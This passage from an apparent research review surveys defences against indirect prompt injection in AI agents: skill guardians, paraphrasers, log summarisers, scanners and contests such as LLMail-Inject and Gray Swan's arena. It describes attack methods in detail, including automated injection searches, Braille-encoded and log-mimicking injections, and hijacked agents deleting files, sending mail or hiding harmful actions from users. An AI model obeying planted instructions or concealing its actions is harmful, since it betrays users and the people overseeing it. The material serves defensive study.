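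The method resembles the checked fields described earlier, but the model itself, rather than ordinary software, checks whether a value has the right format, so a hijacked model could ignore the format. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that false values get through, such as an attacker's address given as the payee's. AgentDojo mainly tests for unauthorised actions, so the low success rates provide little reassurance about the false account number in the supplier's email.

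### Cleaning documents that are supposed to give instructions

Sanitising a document is harder when its harmless part also consists of instructions. Many coding agents use skills, which are files that explain how to do a particular kind of work. Users can download skills from public marketplaces, and an attacker can add an instruction to one. For example, a skill for editing documents might tell the agent to upload a backup of each file to an outside server.

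Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, tested two kinds of skill-reading agents, which they call guardians. A live guardian answers the agent's questions about a skill during the task, so the agent doesn't read the file directly. The other kind rewrites all the files before the task begins. Each guardian ran on the same model as the agent it protected.

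They used 139 combinations of a user task and an injection. The table gives attack success rates, with the share of user tasks completed in brackets:

| Agent's model | No guardian | Live guardian | Files rewritten beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% (80.0%) | 12.9% (82.8%) | 7.2% (87.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% (88.0%) | 2.9% (83.8%) | 5.0% (81.0%) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% (72.0%) | 2.9% (66.0%) | 2.9% (67.0%) |

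The task completion results cover only 100 of the combinations, because in the rest a successful attack could destroy the evidence of whether the agent had completed its task, for instance by deleting the presentation it had just edited.

Warnings alone were less effective than a guardian. A security policy with 48 rules reduced attack success on Sonnet to 26.6%. When Fujinuma and colleagues then warned the agent of the exact attack it was about to face, which no real defender could do, 23.0% of attacks still succeeded.

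The live guardian was weakest when the agent asked for a skill's complete documentation, as it did in about 15% of its queries. A narrow question leads the guardian to leave out unrelated text, which usually includes the injection. When asked for the whole document, it tends to pass on large blocks of text that can contain a well-disguised injection. Short skills were also risky, because the injection made up more of the text and the guardian had less genuine material to compare it with. Attacks through the calendar skill succeeded 43% of the time.

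Attack success rates by number of exchanges between agent and guardian fit this explanation. Attacks succeeded in seven of 61 sessions with one exchange, two of 32 with two, and one of 35 with three or more. These counts are too small to rule out chance. They also total 10 successful attacks, while the headline rate of 12.9% would mean 18, so the breakdown may describe a different set of runs.

Rewriting the files beforehand removed 82.4% of the injections. The rest survived in a form that looked like ordinary documentation, such as a reference to a backup server. A guardian that sees only the file can't check whether the user's company has such a server. The live guardian doesn't have access to the user's task either, but it can at least check whether a passage answers the agent's question.

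The rewriting also damaged the skills. The guardian deleted all 150 supporting files and tried to merge their contents into each skill's main file. PowerPoint skills lost 58% of their text and Word skills lost 52%, while spreadsheet skills more than doubled in length because the guardian expanded the examples. Just over half the rewritten files referred to files that no longer existed. Sonnet still completed more tasks with the rewritten skills, but DeepSeek and Nemotron completed fewer.

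### Paraphrasing and chat-safety filters

A reading agent that paraphrases a document changes its wording but does not check it for attacks. This might break injections that depend on exact phrases, but a faithful paraphrase preserves the injected instruction. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared paraphrasing with other defences for command-line agents, against attacks in files, configuration settings and program output.

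They tested the defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable:

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Labels marking where outside text begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Explicit warnings in the agent's instructions | 14.3% |

Paraphrasing slightly raised attack success on two of the models, by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points on Qwen2.5-14B. The two guard models are classifiers for harmful chat content, and a planted instruction to change a version number or a configuration file may not appear harmful.

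Warnings worked much better here than they did for skills. One likely reason is that a skill file is supposed to guide the agent, so a warning works only if the agent distrusts part of a document it otherwise follows. A comment in a log or a source file has less authority. The effect on usefulness varied widely between models. Under attack, the warnings raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9.

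Nguyen and colleagues caution against applying these reductions elsewhere. They chose the subset because undefended agents did badly on it, and the average attack success rate across their whole benchmark was only 19.6%. The actual rates may also be higher than reported, because GPT-4o-mini judged which attacks had worked, and it missed 24 of 60 runs that human reviewers considered compromised. That sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge probably misses a smaller share overall.

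### Summaries that leave out the attack

These experiments mainly count unauthorised actions. A reading agent with no tools can't take any, but it can still give a false account of what it read. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied this in security operations, where companies use language models to summarise records of network traffic. Attackers write part of these records. For example, a server logs the address a visitor requests, so an attacker can put instructions for the model in the same request as the attack.

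Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial log entries and had GPT-4o-mini analyse them. Each test included 120 entries that recorded an attack such as an SQL injection. The most effective injections against summaries imitated the structure of the log, with a false end to the entry followed by a verdict that it was harmless. They counted an injection as successful if the summary accepted it, omitted the attack, or ended with a harmless verdict that the entry contradicted:

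| Defence | Summaries corrupted |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Tags around each field and a warning that fields are only data | 75% |
| Tags, warning and a keyword filter | 27% |
| Tags, warning and a choice among prewritten summaries | 38% |

The model seldom repeated the attacker's verdict explicitly. In the undefended test, no summary explicitly labelled the entry as benign, but 96% left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched for suspicious verdicts would therefore have missed nearly all the successful injections. Injections disguised as encoded text never worked in the same test, which suggests that the model normally reported the attacks.

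Like the typed values described earlier, the prewritten summaries keep out the attacker's text, but an injection can still influence which summary the model chooses. A privileged agent can't easily notice a wrong choice, because it never sees the original and the summary doesn't show what was left out.

The results come from one small model and artificial logs, and Pandey and Bhujang didn't let the attacker revise an injection after seeing the outcome. They found that summarising was more vulnerable than sorting entries into categories, where the same kind of injection made the undefended model misclassify only 17% of the malicious entries. A summariser has to select what is important enough to mention, which gives an injection more opportunities to influence the answer. False claims to be an administrator worked better against classification, succeeding 68% of the time.

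Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields that support any verdict of "harmless", which ordinary software or a person could then check against the original record. They would also require such evidence before the model may recommend doing nothing about an alert.

### Readers that keep their tools

Splitting an agent in two provides little protection if the half that reads untrusted text can also act. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an orchestrator's trust in a subagent depends on the label showing which model the subagent runs on. In the systems tested, the orchestrator holds the user's request but can't change files itself, and every change goes through one of four subagents.

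In one example, MiniMax-M3 was the orchestrator and the task involved a web page with a planted instruction to delete a file. When the subagents were labelled accurately, one fetched the page, and the orchestrator identified the instruction as untrusted and ignored it. In another run, all four subagents used a weaker model, MiniMax-M2.5, but were labelled as top-tier models. The subagent that fetched the page also ran the command to delete the file, and the orchestrator never flagged the injection.

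This wasn't a clean test of hijacking, because Mao and colleagues had privately given that subagent the goal of following the attack and had changed the subagents' models as well as their labels. But the run shows what a compromised reader can do with command-line access. The orchestrator's lack of tools didn't protect the file. A reading agent that could only return text would have needed to get the instruction past the orchestrator first.

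Reviewing a subagent's report afterwards is a poor substitute for limiting its tools. Mao and colleagues looked at runs in which all four subagents had answered and one answer contradicted another. The risky advice spread in 13.4% of cases when the orchestrator corrected its course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so after. Once a dangerous action had been completed, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

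### Time and tokens

A sanitiser is slow because it has to write out every tool result again. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Bhagwatkar and colleagues recorded these total running times:

| Defence | Harmless tasks | Attacked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 511 s | 5,918 s |
| Sanitiser | 1,697 s | 20,811 s |
| Minimiser and sanitiser | 2,384 s | 25,407 s |

The sanitiser made the agent more than three times slower. For a typical task, the models wrote 723 tokens with the sanitiser and 271 without it. They read only about half as many tokens with it, even though every result passed through an extra model. The overhead depends heavily on the documents, because the sanitiser's rewrite of a long tool result is also long. The average number of tokens written per task was 5.5 times as high with the sanitiser, compared with 2.7 times for the typical task.

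Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the sanitiser as 2.5 times faster than CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance. They measured this on attacked tasks in the banking and Slack settings. On harmless tasks, which would make up most of an ordinary user's work, the sanitiser took 700 seconds and CaMeL took 839.

Checking an action before it happens also takes time. When Mao and colleagues required MiniMax-M3 to make such a check, the average time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds in one of the three agent programs they tested. Fujinuma and colleagues avoid delays during the task by rewriting skills beforehand. This works because a skill seldom changes, but new emails can't be rewritten before they arrive.

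### New wording for the same attacks

A fixed test uses only a few phrasings, so a defence may do well because it recognises them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's Slack setting with an attack in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one had failed:

1. They used a standard AgentDojo injection.
2. They tried seven templates that present the injection as routine or trusted information. Some also contain an obvious fake attack for the defence to find and remove.
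3. A language model rewrote the injection over ten rounds, using a description of the defence, examples of earlier attempts and feedback from the defence itself.

| Defence | First stage | Added by the second | Added by the third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitiser | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor, which finds and deletes suspicious passages, failed mostly at the second stage, before any attack had adapted to it. The comparison may be unfair to PromptArmor, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce its published AgentDojo results and so may have tested a weaker version. The sanitiser failed less often overall, but third-stage attacks succeeded in about a fifth of the cases that had survived the first two stages, compared with about an eighth for PromptArmor.

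Two of the successful attacks show how a sanitiser can fail. In one, it deleted the fake attack and explained why, but kept the real injection because it appeared to be a verified request from the user. In the other, the injection was written in Braille. The sanitiser recognised the characters as a possible danger, but translated them into plain English and passed the result to the agent, which made the attacker's hotel booking. A filter that could only delete text could not have translated the injection.

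Fujinuma and colleagues also found that new wording made a large difference. They had a language model propose 50 ways of presenting an injection within a skill and tested each one on Sonnet 4.5 without a guardian. They kept three of the most successful and also translated the skills into Spanish and Japanese. They then tested the guardians on the 43 combinations of task and injection where the discovered attacks had done well. An attack counted as successful if any version in the group worked in at least two of three runs:

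| Versions tried | No guardian | Live guardian | Files rewritten beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 55.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Original and translations | 69.8% | 11.6% | 23.3% |
| Original and discovered versions | 81.4% | 16.3% | 30.2% |
| All versions | 81.4% | 18.6% | 39.5% |

The live guardian and the rewritten files did equally well against the original wording, but the rewritten files were about twice as vulnerable when the attacker could try every version. Part of the increase reflects the number of attempts. However, the search never used a guardian, so the attacks were not adapted to the guardians. An attacker who searched for wording that gets past a guardian would probably do better.

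### What fixed attacks can and cannot show

A fixed attack that succeeds proves that a system has a weakness, and its success rate is a minimum for what an attacker could achieve against that system. The minimum may not apply to other systems. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 combinations of task and attack that had worked in one agent program, using the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. An attack can therefore fail because of the software around the model, even if the defence contributes nothing.

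Fixed tests are better suited to measuring how a defence affects benign utility and running time on harmless tasks, because these don't depend on the attacker's skill. They can also catch basic errors, such as a sanitiser that lets well-known injections through. But they can't rank defences whose attack success rates are all close to zero. In the published AgentDojo results that Bhagwatkar and colleagues collected, PromptArmor's attack success rate was 0.47%, less than half a percentage point above the sanitiser's, but in their three-stage test the difference was 45.5 points.

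A large number of test cases doesn't solve this problem if they all use the same wording. AgentDojo's 949 cases combine many tasks and goals, but a standard attack places each goal in the same template, so a defence that recognises the template can stop all 949. The statistical upper limit on the attack success rate would then be about 0.4%, but this limit applies only to new tasks and goals presented in that template, not to attacks worded differently.

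## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defence

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of injections so that it would learn to ignore them. Its researchers then replayed 1,799 test prompts containing attacks built for Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when they ran their attack software against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best attack in one calendar test succeeded 94.6% of the time. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* acknowledges that the first result alone would have led the researchers to overestimate the new model's robustness.

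An attacker can study a defence before choosing an attack. Anyone can download an open scanner such as PIGuard, or sign up for a popular assistant, and test attacks in private. Security researchers therefore judge a defence by the best attack anyone can find. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers working on image classifiers learned this when variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

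### An automated search for injections

In a study published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of these defences, but the study's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the majority. Two of the 12 deal only with users who try to get harmful answers from a model. Six are scanners or behavioural tests of the kinds described earlier: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's commercial scanner Model Armor, MELON and DataSentinel.

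For all of these except DataSentinel, they used an automated search on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workspace settings. It works like this:

1. A language model reads a selection of earlier attempts with their results, and writes new candidate injections.
2. The software plants each candidate in the simulated account and runs the protected agent.
3. A second model scores the attempt from 1 to 10 for how close it came to the attacker's goal. The search also receives the detector's verdict and its confidence score.
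4. The software stores the best candidates, keeping a variety of styles, and starts again. It stops after 800 tries.

These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The last column counts only the cases in which the search succeeded:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Success of AgentDojo's standard attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
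| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but it stopped the agent from completing almost half the harmless tasks it could otherwise do. PromptGuard rarely interfered with harmless tasks because it rarely flagged anything, even the standard attack. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would provide even the small protection shown in the table if a developer adjusted them to an acceptable false positive rate.

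The choice of agent mattered about as much as the choice of detector. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, yet the search hijacked the undefended model in 75% of cases. PIGuard reduced this to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, while PromptGuard made no difference.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a detector that doesn't know the user's task can't reliably tell them from genuine ones. Nasr and colleagues say that stacking detectors doesn't solve this, and that their attacks still got past several detectors combined. But they give much less detail about combinations than about single defences, so their study doesn't show how much each extra detector adds.

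### MELON and DataSentinel

MELON compares the agent's tool calls with those from a second run that leaves out the user's request. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases without any information about how the defence works. Some injections happened to take effect in the real run but not in the second one. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it quickly produced injections that behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

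Better training wouldn't remove this weakness, because an attacker who knows about the second run can write an instruction that depends on the user's request.

DataSentinel checks whether a text stops a detection model from repeating a secret key. To test it, researchers trained an attacking model by trial and error. DataSentinel was built for simple language tasks, so the attacker tried to make an application sort messages into spam and normal when the user had asked whether they were positive or negative, or the reverse. The application did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the injection got past DataSentinel every time. The attacking model did badly at first, then improved suddenly after it found a few texts that partly worked. It eventually succeeded by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

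This attacker's training score depended partly on how likely the detection model was to return the key. An outsider might not have this information, because it comes from inside the defence.

### Five hundred human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired an AgentDojo task with an attacker's goal, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Each challenge had at least one successful attacker.

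The contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the challenges. Together, the contestants succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. The contestants had an advantage in this comparison, because hundreds of them had separate chances and the search ran only once per challenge. But the best single contestant to attempt all 29 still did better than the search, succeeding on 75%.

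The success rate per submission was much lower, but it can mislead because it depends on what contestants chose to submit as well as on the defence. With PromptGuard switched on, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% on the same task without it. The rate was higher with PromptGuard for five of the six models. A scanner that blocks text can hardly make an agent easier to hijack, so the difference probably comes from what contestants submitted. For instance, the rules rewarded short prompts, so people who had found a working injection kept submitting shorter versions of it.

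Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other systems that fix their plan in advance, because the attacks would be guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen cases. Their results are strong evidence against relying on scanners, but they are not evidence against isolation.

### Eight defences around Gemini

Google's May 2025 study used Gemini 2.0 to test eight defences that work outside the model. In the test scenario, a user asks the assistant to summarise a calendar invitation containing an injection. The injection is meant to make the assistant write the user's passport number into the shared event, where the attacker can read it. The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same injection has to work across many conversations. The researchers measured how often the attacks succeeded on 500 conversations that their attack software hadn't used.

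The tests used three kinds of automated attack. In the first, one model proposes injections and another model criticises them. The second adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that help. The third develops many versions in parallel and drops the weakest. In a wider set of tests on the undefended model, a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

The table shows the most successful of the three attacks against each defence. In the first column of results, the researchers developed the attacks on an undefended model and then switched the defence on. In the second, they developed them with the defence running:

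| Defence | Developed without the defence | Developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining injections to the model, with examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text with special tokens | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| A warning placed after the outside text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| The same model reviewing its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
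| A classifier that sees the outside text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| A classifier that sees the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adapted attack did at least as well as the unadapted one in 16 of the 24 pairings of a defence with an attack. Google's researchers suspect that some defences gave the attack software poor feedback, which made the search for a working attack harder without making the agent safer. An attacker can use whichever version works better, so the higher figure in each row is the fairer measure. By that measure, the perplexity filter was useless, and the classifier that sees the outside text let through 68.2% of attacks.

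The perplexity filter also shows why an average detection rate is a poor guide. In the test described earlier, it caught roughly 70% of random-token attacks. In this test, the best such attack got past it and succeeded 97.8% of the time, because the attacker could try several and keep the one that passed.

Of the eight defences, paraphrasing is the most similar to a reading agent that returns free text. It did little against attacks written without it in mind, and almost nothing against the strongest attack adapted to it. The sanitiser did better on AgentDojo, where it let 30% of staged attacks through, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

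The most successful defence was a classifier that checked whether the assistant's proposed response was a plausible result of the user's request. It never read the attacker's text, so an injection could manipulate it only through the response. The test suited this classifier well, because copying a passport number into an event is not a plausible result of a request to summarise a meeting. The classifier would probably miss the false account number in the supplier's email. Google's researchers also caution that the classifiers and the warning probably look better in this simple one-step test than they would against a longer attack.

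Combining layers did help somewhat. The strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time on the specially trained Gemini 2.5 with no other defence, and 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 with the warning, which told the model not to reveal any private information. With both the training and the warning, it succeeded 6.2% of the time. Most of that protection came from the warning, but a developer couldn't always use it, because a real assistant often has to share private information with people the user trusts.

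### LLMail-Inject

The most direct public test of layered scanning is a contest that Microsoft ran with academic partners. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the target, an assistant that answers questions about a user's email and has a tool for sending messages. Contestants wrote an email to the user and won if it reached the model, avoided detection and made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address, although the user had asked only for a summary or an answer.

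The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had 621 registered participants in 292 teams, who made 370,724 submissions. A second round that spring added 218 participants and 90,916 submissions. Microsoft told the contestants how each defence worked. They couldn't see the assistant's reply, but learned after each attempt whether their email had been retrieved, whether a detector had flagged it and whether the assistant had sent the right message.

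There were four separate defences: Spotlighting, Microsoft's own scanner Prompt Shield, TaskTracker, and a language model acting as a judge. A fifth option combined them all, so that an attack had to beat every one. The contest also had four levels, which differed in what the user asked and how many emails the assistant read:

| Level | User's request | Tries to beat Prompt Shield | Tries to beat TaskTracker | Tries to beat the judge |
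|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the two latest emails | 157 | 224 | 677 |
| 2 | Summarise the ten latest emails | 49 | 129 | 225 |
| 3 | Answer a question about a project | 46 | 86 | 518 |
| 4 | Answer a question about a budget | 55 | 165 | 535 |

In levels 3 and 4, the attacker's email also had to rank among the ten most relevant to the question. In level 4, the outgoing message had to include a confidential profit forecast from another email. The figures are the average number of submissions a team made before its first success in the first round. The counts varied enormously between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate how hard the task was.

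Teams attacking GPT-4o-mini succeeded least often at Level 1, although it looks the simplest. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the model follows its proper instructions less reliably when it has more text to read. If so, an assistant that summarises a whole inbox at once is at greater risk than one that processes a couple of emails at a time.

### What the combined defences achieved

About 24,400 first-round submissions made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted, but about 21,400 of these (88%) failed because a detector flagged them.

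Detectors also seem to have forced attackers to write weaker injections. The assistant tried to send an email in about 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged and only 4% of those that went undetected. The comparison is rough, because Spotlighting has no detector and all submissions against it count as undetected. But disguising an instruction from a scanner plausibly also makes the agent less likely to follow it, which is one of the better arguments for scanning.

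Success per submission says little about whether a persistent attacker would get through in the end. For that, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted the share of teams that beat a defence at least once, out of those that tried. On level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Defence | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% |
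| All combined | 16.6% |

Combining the defences cut the share of successful teams to about half the share that beat the best single defence. If the three detectors had failed independently, 8.4% of teams would have beaten all three, even before counting Spotlighting. The actual figure was twice that, or about one team in six, which is a lot for a system with every layer running. Some of the gap must reflect skill, since a team that can beat one detector is more likely to beat another, but real attackers differ in skill too.

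Combining the layers also increased false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,000 genuine emails from a public collection of messages from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Prompt Shield flagged none, the judge flagged 5.0% and two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. Together they flagged 10.0%, which the researchers consider too high for real use. At that rate, someone who receives 100 emails a day would have about ten held back.

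### The second round

For the second round, Microsoft updated Prompt Shield, gave TaskTracker newer models, improved the judge's instructions, stripped out special tokens and blocked sentences that resembled successful attacks from the first round. This time, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini.

This is the best result for layered scanning in any public test with adapting attackers, but the second round lasted only five weeks and drew about a quarter as many submissions as the first. The model behind the defences also mattered. On the published leaderboard for level 1, three teams beat the full set of defences when the assistant ran on Phi-3, an older and weaker model. Microsoft also changed so much at once that nobody can tell which change helped most.

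The attackers also improved between rounds. The original version of Prompt Shield's classifier detected 60.4% of the first-round emails that made the assistant use its sending tool, but only 42.5% of similar emails from the second round. The judge's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, while the newer versions of TaskTracker did slightly better. Detection rates seem to fall fastest for classifiers that look only at wording, as attackers change their wording.

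The contest's attacks still worked on later models. Replayed without changes, they succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. They also succeeded 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, although attacks in existing benchmarks had succeeded less than 5% of the time on it. Abdelnabi and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections based on the types of attack that had worked. Without further revision, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

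All the attacks had much the same goal of getting an email sent. No user in the contest asked for one, so an assistant that chose its tool calls before reading the inbox would not have planned to send any. The contest shows what scanning can do for an agent that keeps its tools while reading strangers' mail, but it doesn't show that the agent needs to keep them.

### A contest without scanners

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was a contest with a wider range of tasks, run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and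 also gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all of these. The organisers asked providers to switch off any filters, so the results describe the models alone and give a baseline for what a scanner would have to stop.

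Although only a small share of attempts succeeded, contestants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate as they made more attempts, and showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Repeated attempts help attackers less than the success rate of a single attempt would suggest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, in which one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. Some situations are evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts help less in those.

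Attacks also carried over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded on Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical injections succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an injection on one strong model and have a fair chance that it will work on an assistant they have never tested.

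### Do real attackers behave like this?

One fair criticism of adaptive tests is that these attackers had unusual advantages. Nasr and colleagues' search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an email assistant would never show to a stranger. Gray Swan's contestants could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find out such things first, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge. Hundreds of failed attempts on one mailbox might also alert the owner or the provider, but Google's researchers deliberately ignored rate limits and monitoring.

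Several results suggest that attackers can manage without these advantages. Anyone can download an open detector and see its scores. The search beat MELON in most cases before it had any information about the defence, and the people in Nasr and colleagues' contest didn't know which defences they faced. Microsoft's contestants never saw the assistant's reply. The attacker in the AutoDojo experiment described earlier also had little feedback, but still got some injections past PIGuard. Google's attacks worked on conversations they hadn't been developed on, so the attacker didn't need to know the victim's conversation.

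The median successful search against the detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 20 and 46 tries, and an attacker can make them on their own account before emailing the victim. This weakens the objection that such attacks need too many tries to be practical. Practising this way works less well if the victim's system has private instructions, unusual tools or a scanner that the attacker can't obtain. Developers therefore gain some protection by keeping such details private, provided they don't depend on it.

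Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to one-step attacks. That seems too strong, because the rates average over contestants of very different ability, and a skilled attacker could do better than the average even with less information. The rates also don't measure how often attacks happen, which depends on how many people try and what they want.

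Criminals often don't need to adapt. Sending a known injection to thousands of people costs almost nothing, and some recipients will have no defence. A scanner is useful against this kind of attack. PIGuard, for example, cut the success of AgentDojo's standard attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. Nasr and colleagues accept this and call detectors "useful—but limited". They studied whether a defence can be broken, and deliberately didn't study how much effort it takes.

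The developer therefore has to decide which attacker to plan for. If a mistake would do little harm, stopping attacks that take little money or time may be enough. If the agent can make payments, an attacker has a reason to spend $10 and an afternoon on a better injection, so the developer should assume that the scanner will sometimes fail.

Newer contests are moving closer to real conditions. The AI developer Reflection reported in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) that Gray Swan held further rounds of its contest up to August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for indirect injections against production agents, which include the software around the model.

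## What deployed products use and what their makers report

Contests and experiments mostly test one defence at a time, but companies that sell AI assistants run several at once. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic scan the text their assistants read. OpenAI relies more on limiting what a hijacked assistant can do. A few products also use reading agents.

### Microsoft's and Google's layers

In July 2025, Microsoft described how it protects products such as Copilot, its office assistant. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to detect injections with certainty.

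Microsoft's method for marking untrusted text, Spotlighting, has three versions. The software can put a random delimiter before and after the text, insert a special character between the words, or encode the text in a format the model can decode. In each version, the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text, so the protection still depends on the model following that instruction.

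Prompt Shields, Microsoft's scanner, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When it flags text, the application using it must block the text or respond another way. The alerts can also go to a company's security staff, who can compare them with other signs of an attack. Teams in the LLMail-Inject contest often beat both Prompt Shields and Spotlighting.

Microsoft therefore designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed. Companies can restrict which files Copilot may use. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through an image's URL, Microsoft blocked that route and then similar ones, including some untrusted links. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

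Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers around Gemini, in addition to training the model on attacks:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. The system then removes the harmful content or blocks the whole response.
- Reminders placed around the content tell the model to keep to the user's task.
- Software refuses to display external images and removes suspicious links. Google says this protects Gemini from EchoLeak, a known leak through images.
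- Gemini asks the user to confirm risky operations, such as deleting calendar events.
- A notice tells the user when a defence has stopped an attack.

Google was still introducing the classifiers when it published this list in June 2025. Google also says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure is for Gmail's ordinary filters. Neither company's account includes a success rate for injections, so readers can't tell from them how well the layers work.

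In the supplier example, blocking images and links would close two routes by which the firm's correspondence could leak, but it wouldn't stop an assistant that can send email from forwarding the messages. To prevent that, the firm would depend on a confirmation step and on the owner reading it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which software makes most of these decisions. By September 2026, auto mode was the default. It works like this:

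1. The agent uses a tool, for example to fetch a web page.
2. A scanner, which Anthropic calls a probe, checks the result before the agent sees it. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning and lets the text through.
3. The agent chooses its next action. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, need no further check.
4. A second model checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It decides whether the user authorised the action.
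5. If the second model refuses, the agent learns why and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or anything the agent wrote to explain itself. An injection in a web page therefore can't reach the second model directly, and neither can a hijacked agent's justification for its action. The most successful classifier in Google's tests of Gemini had the same advantage.

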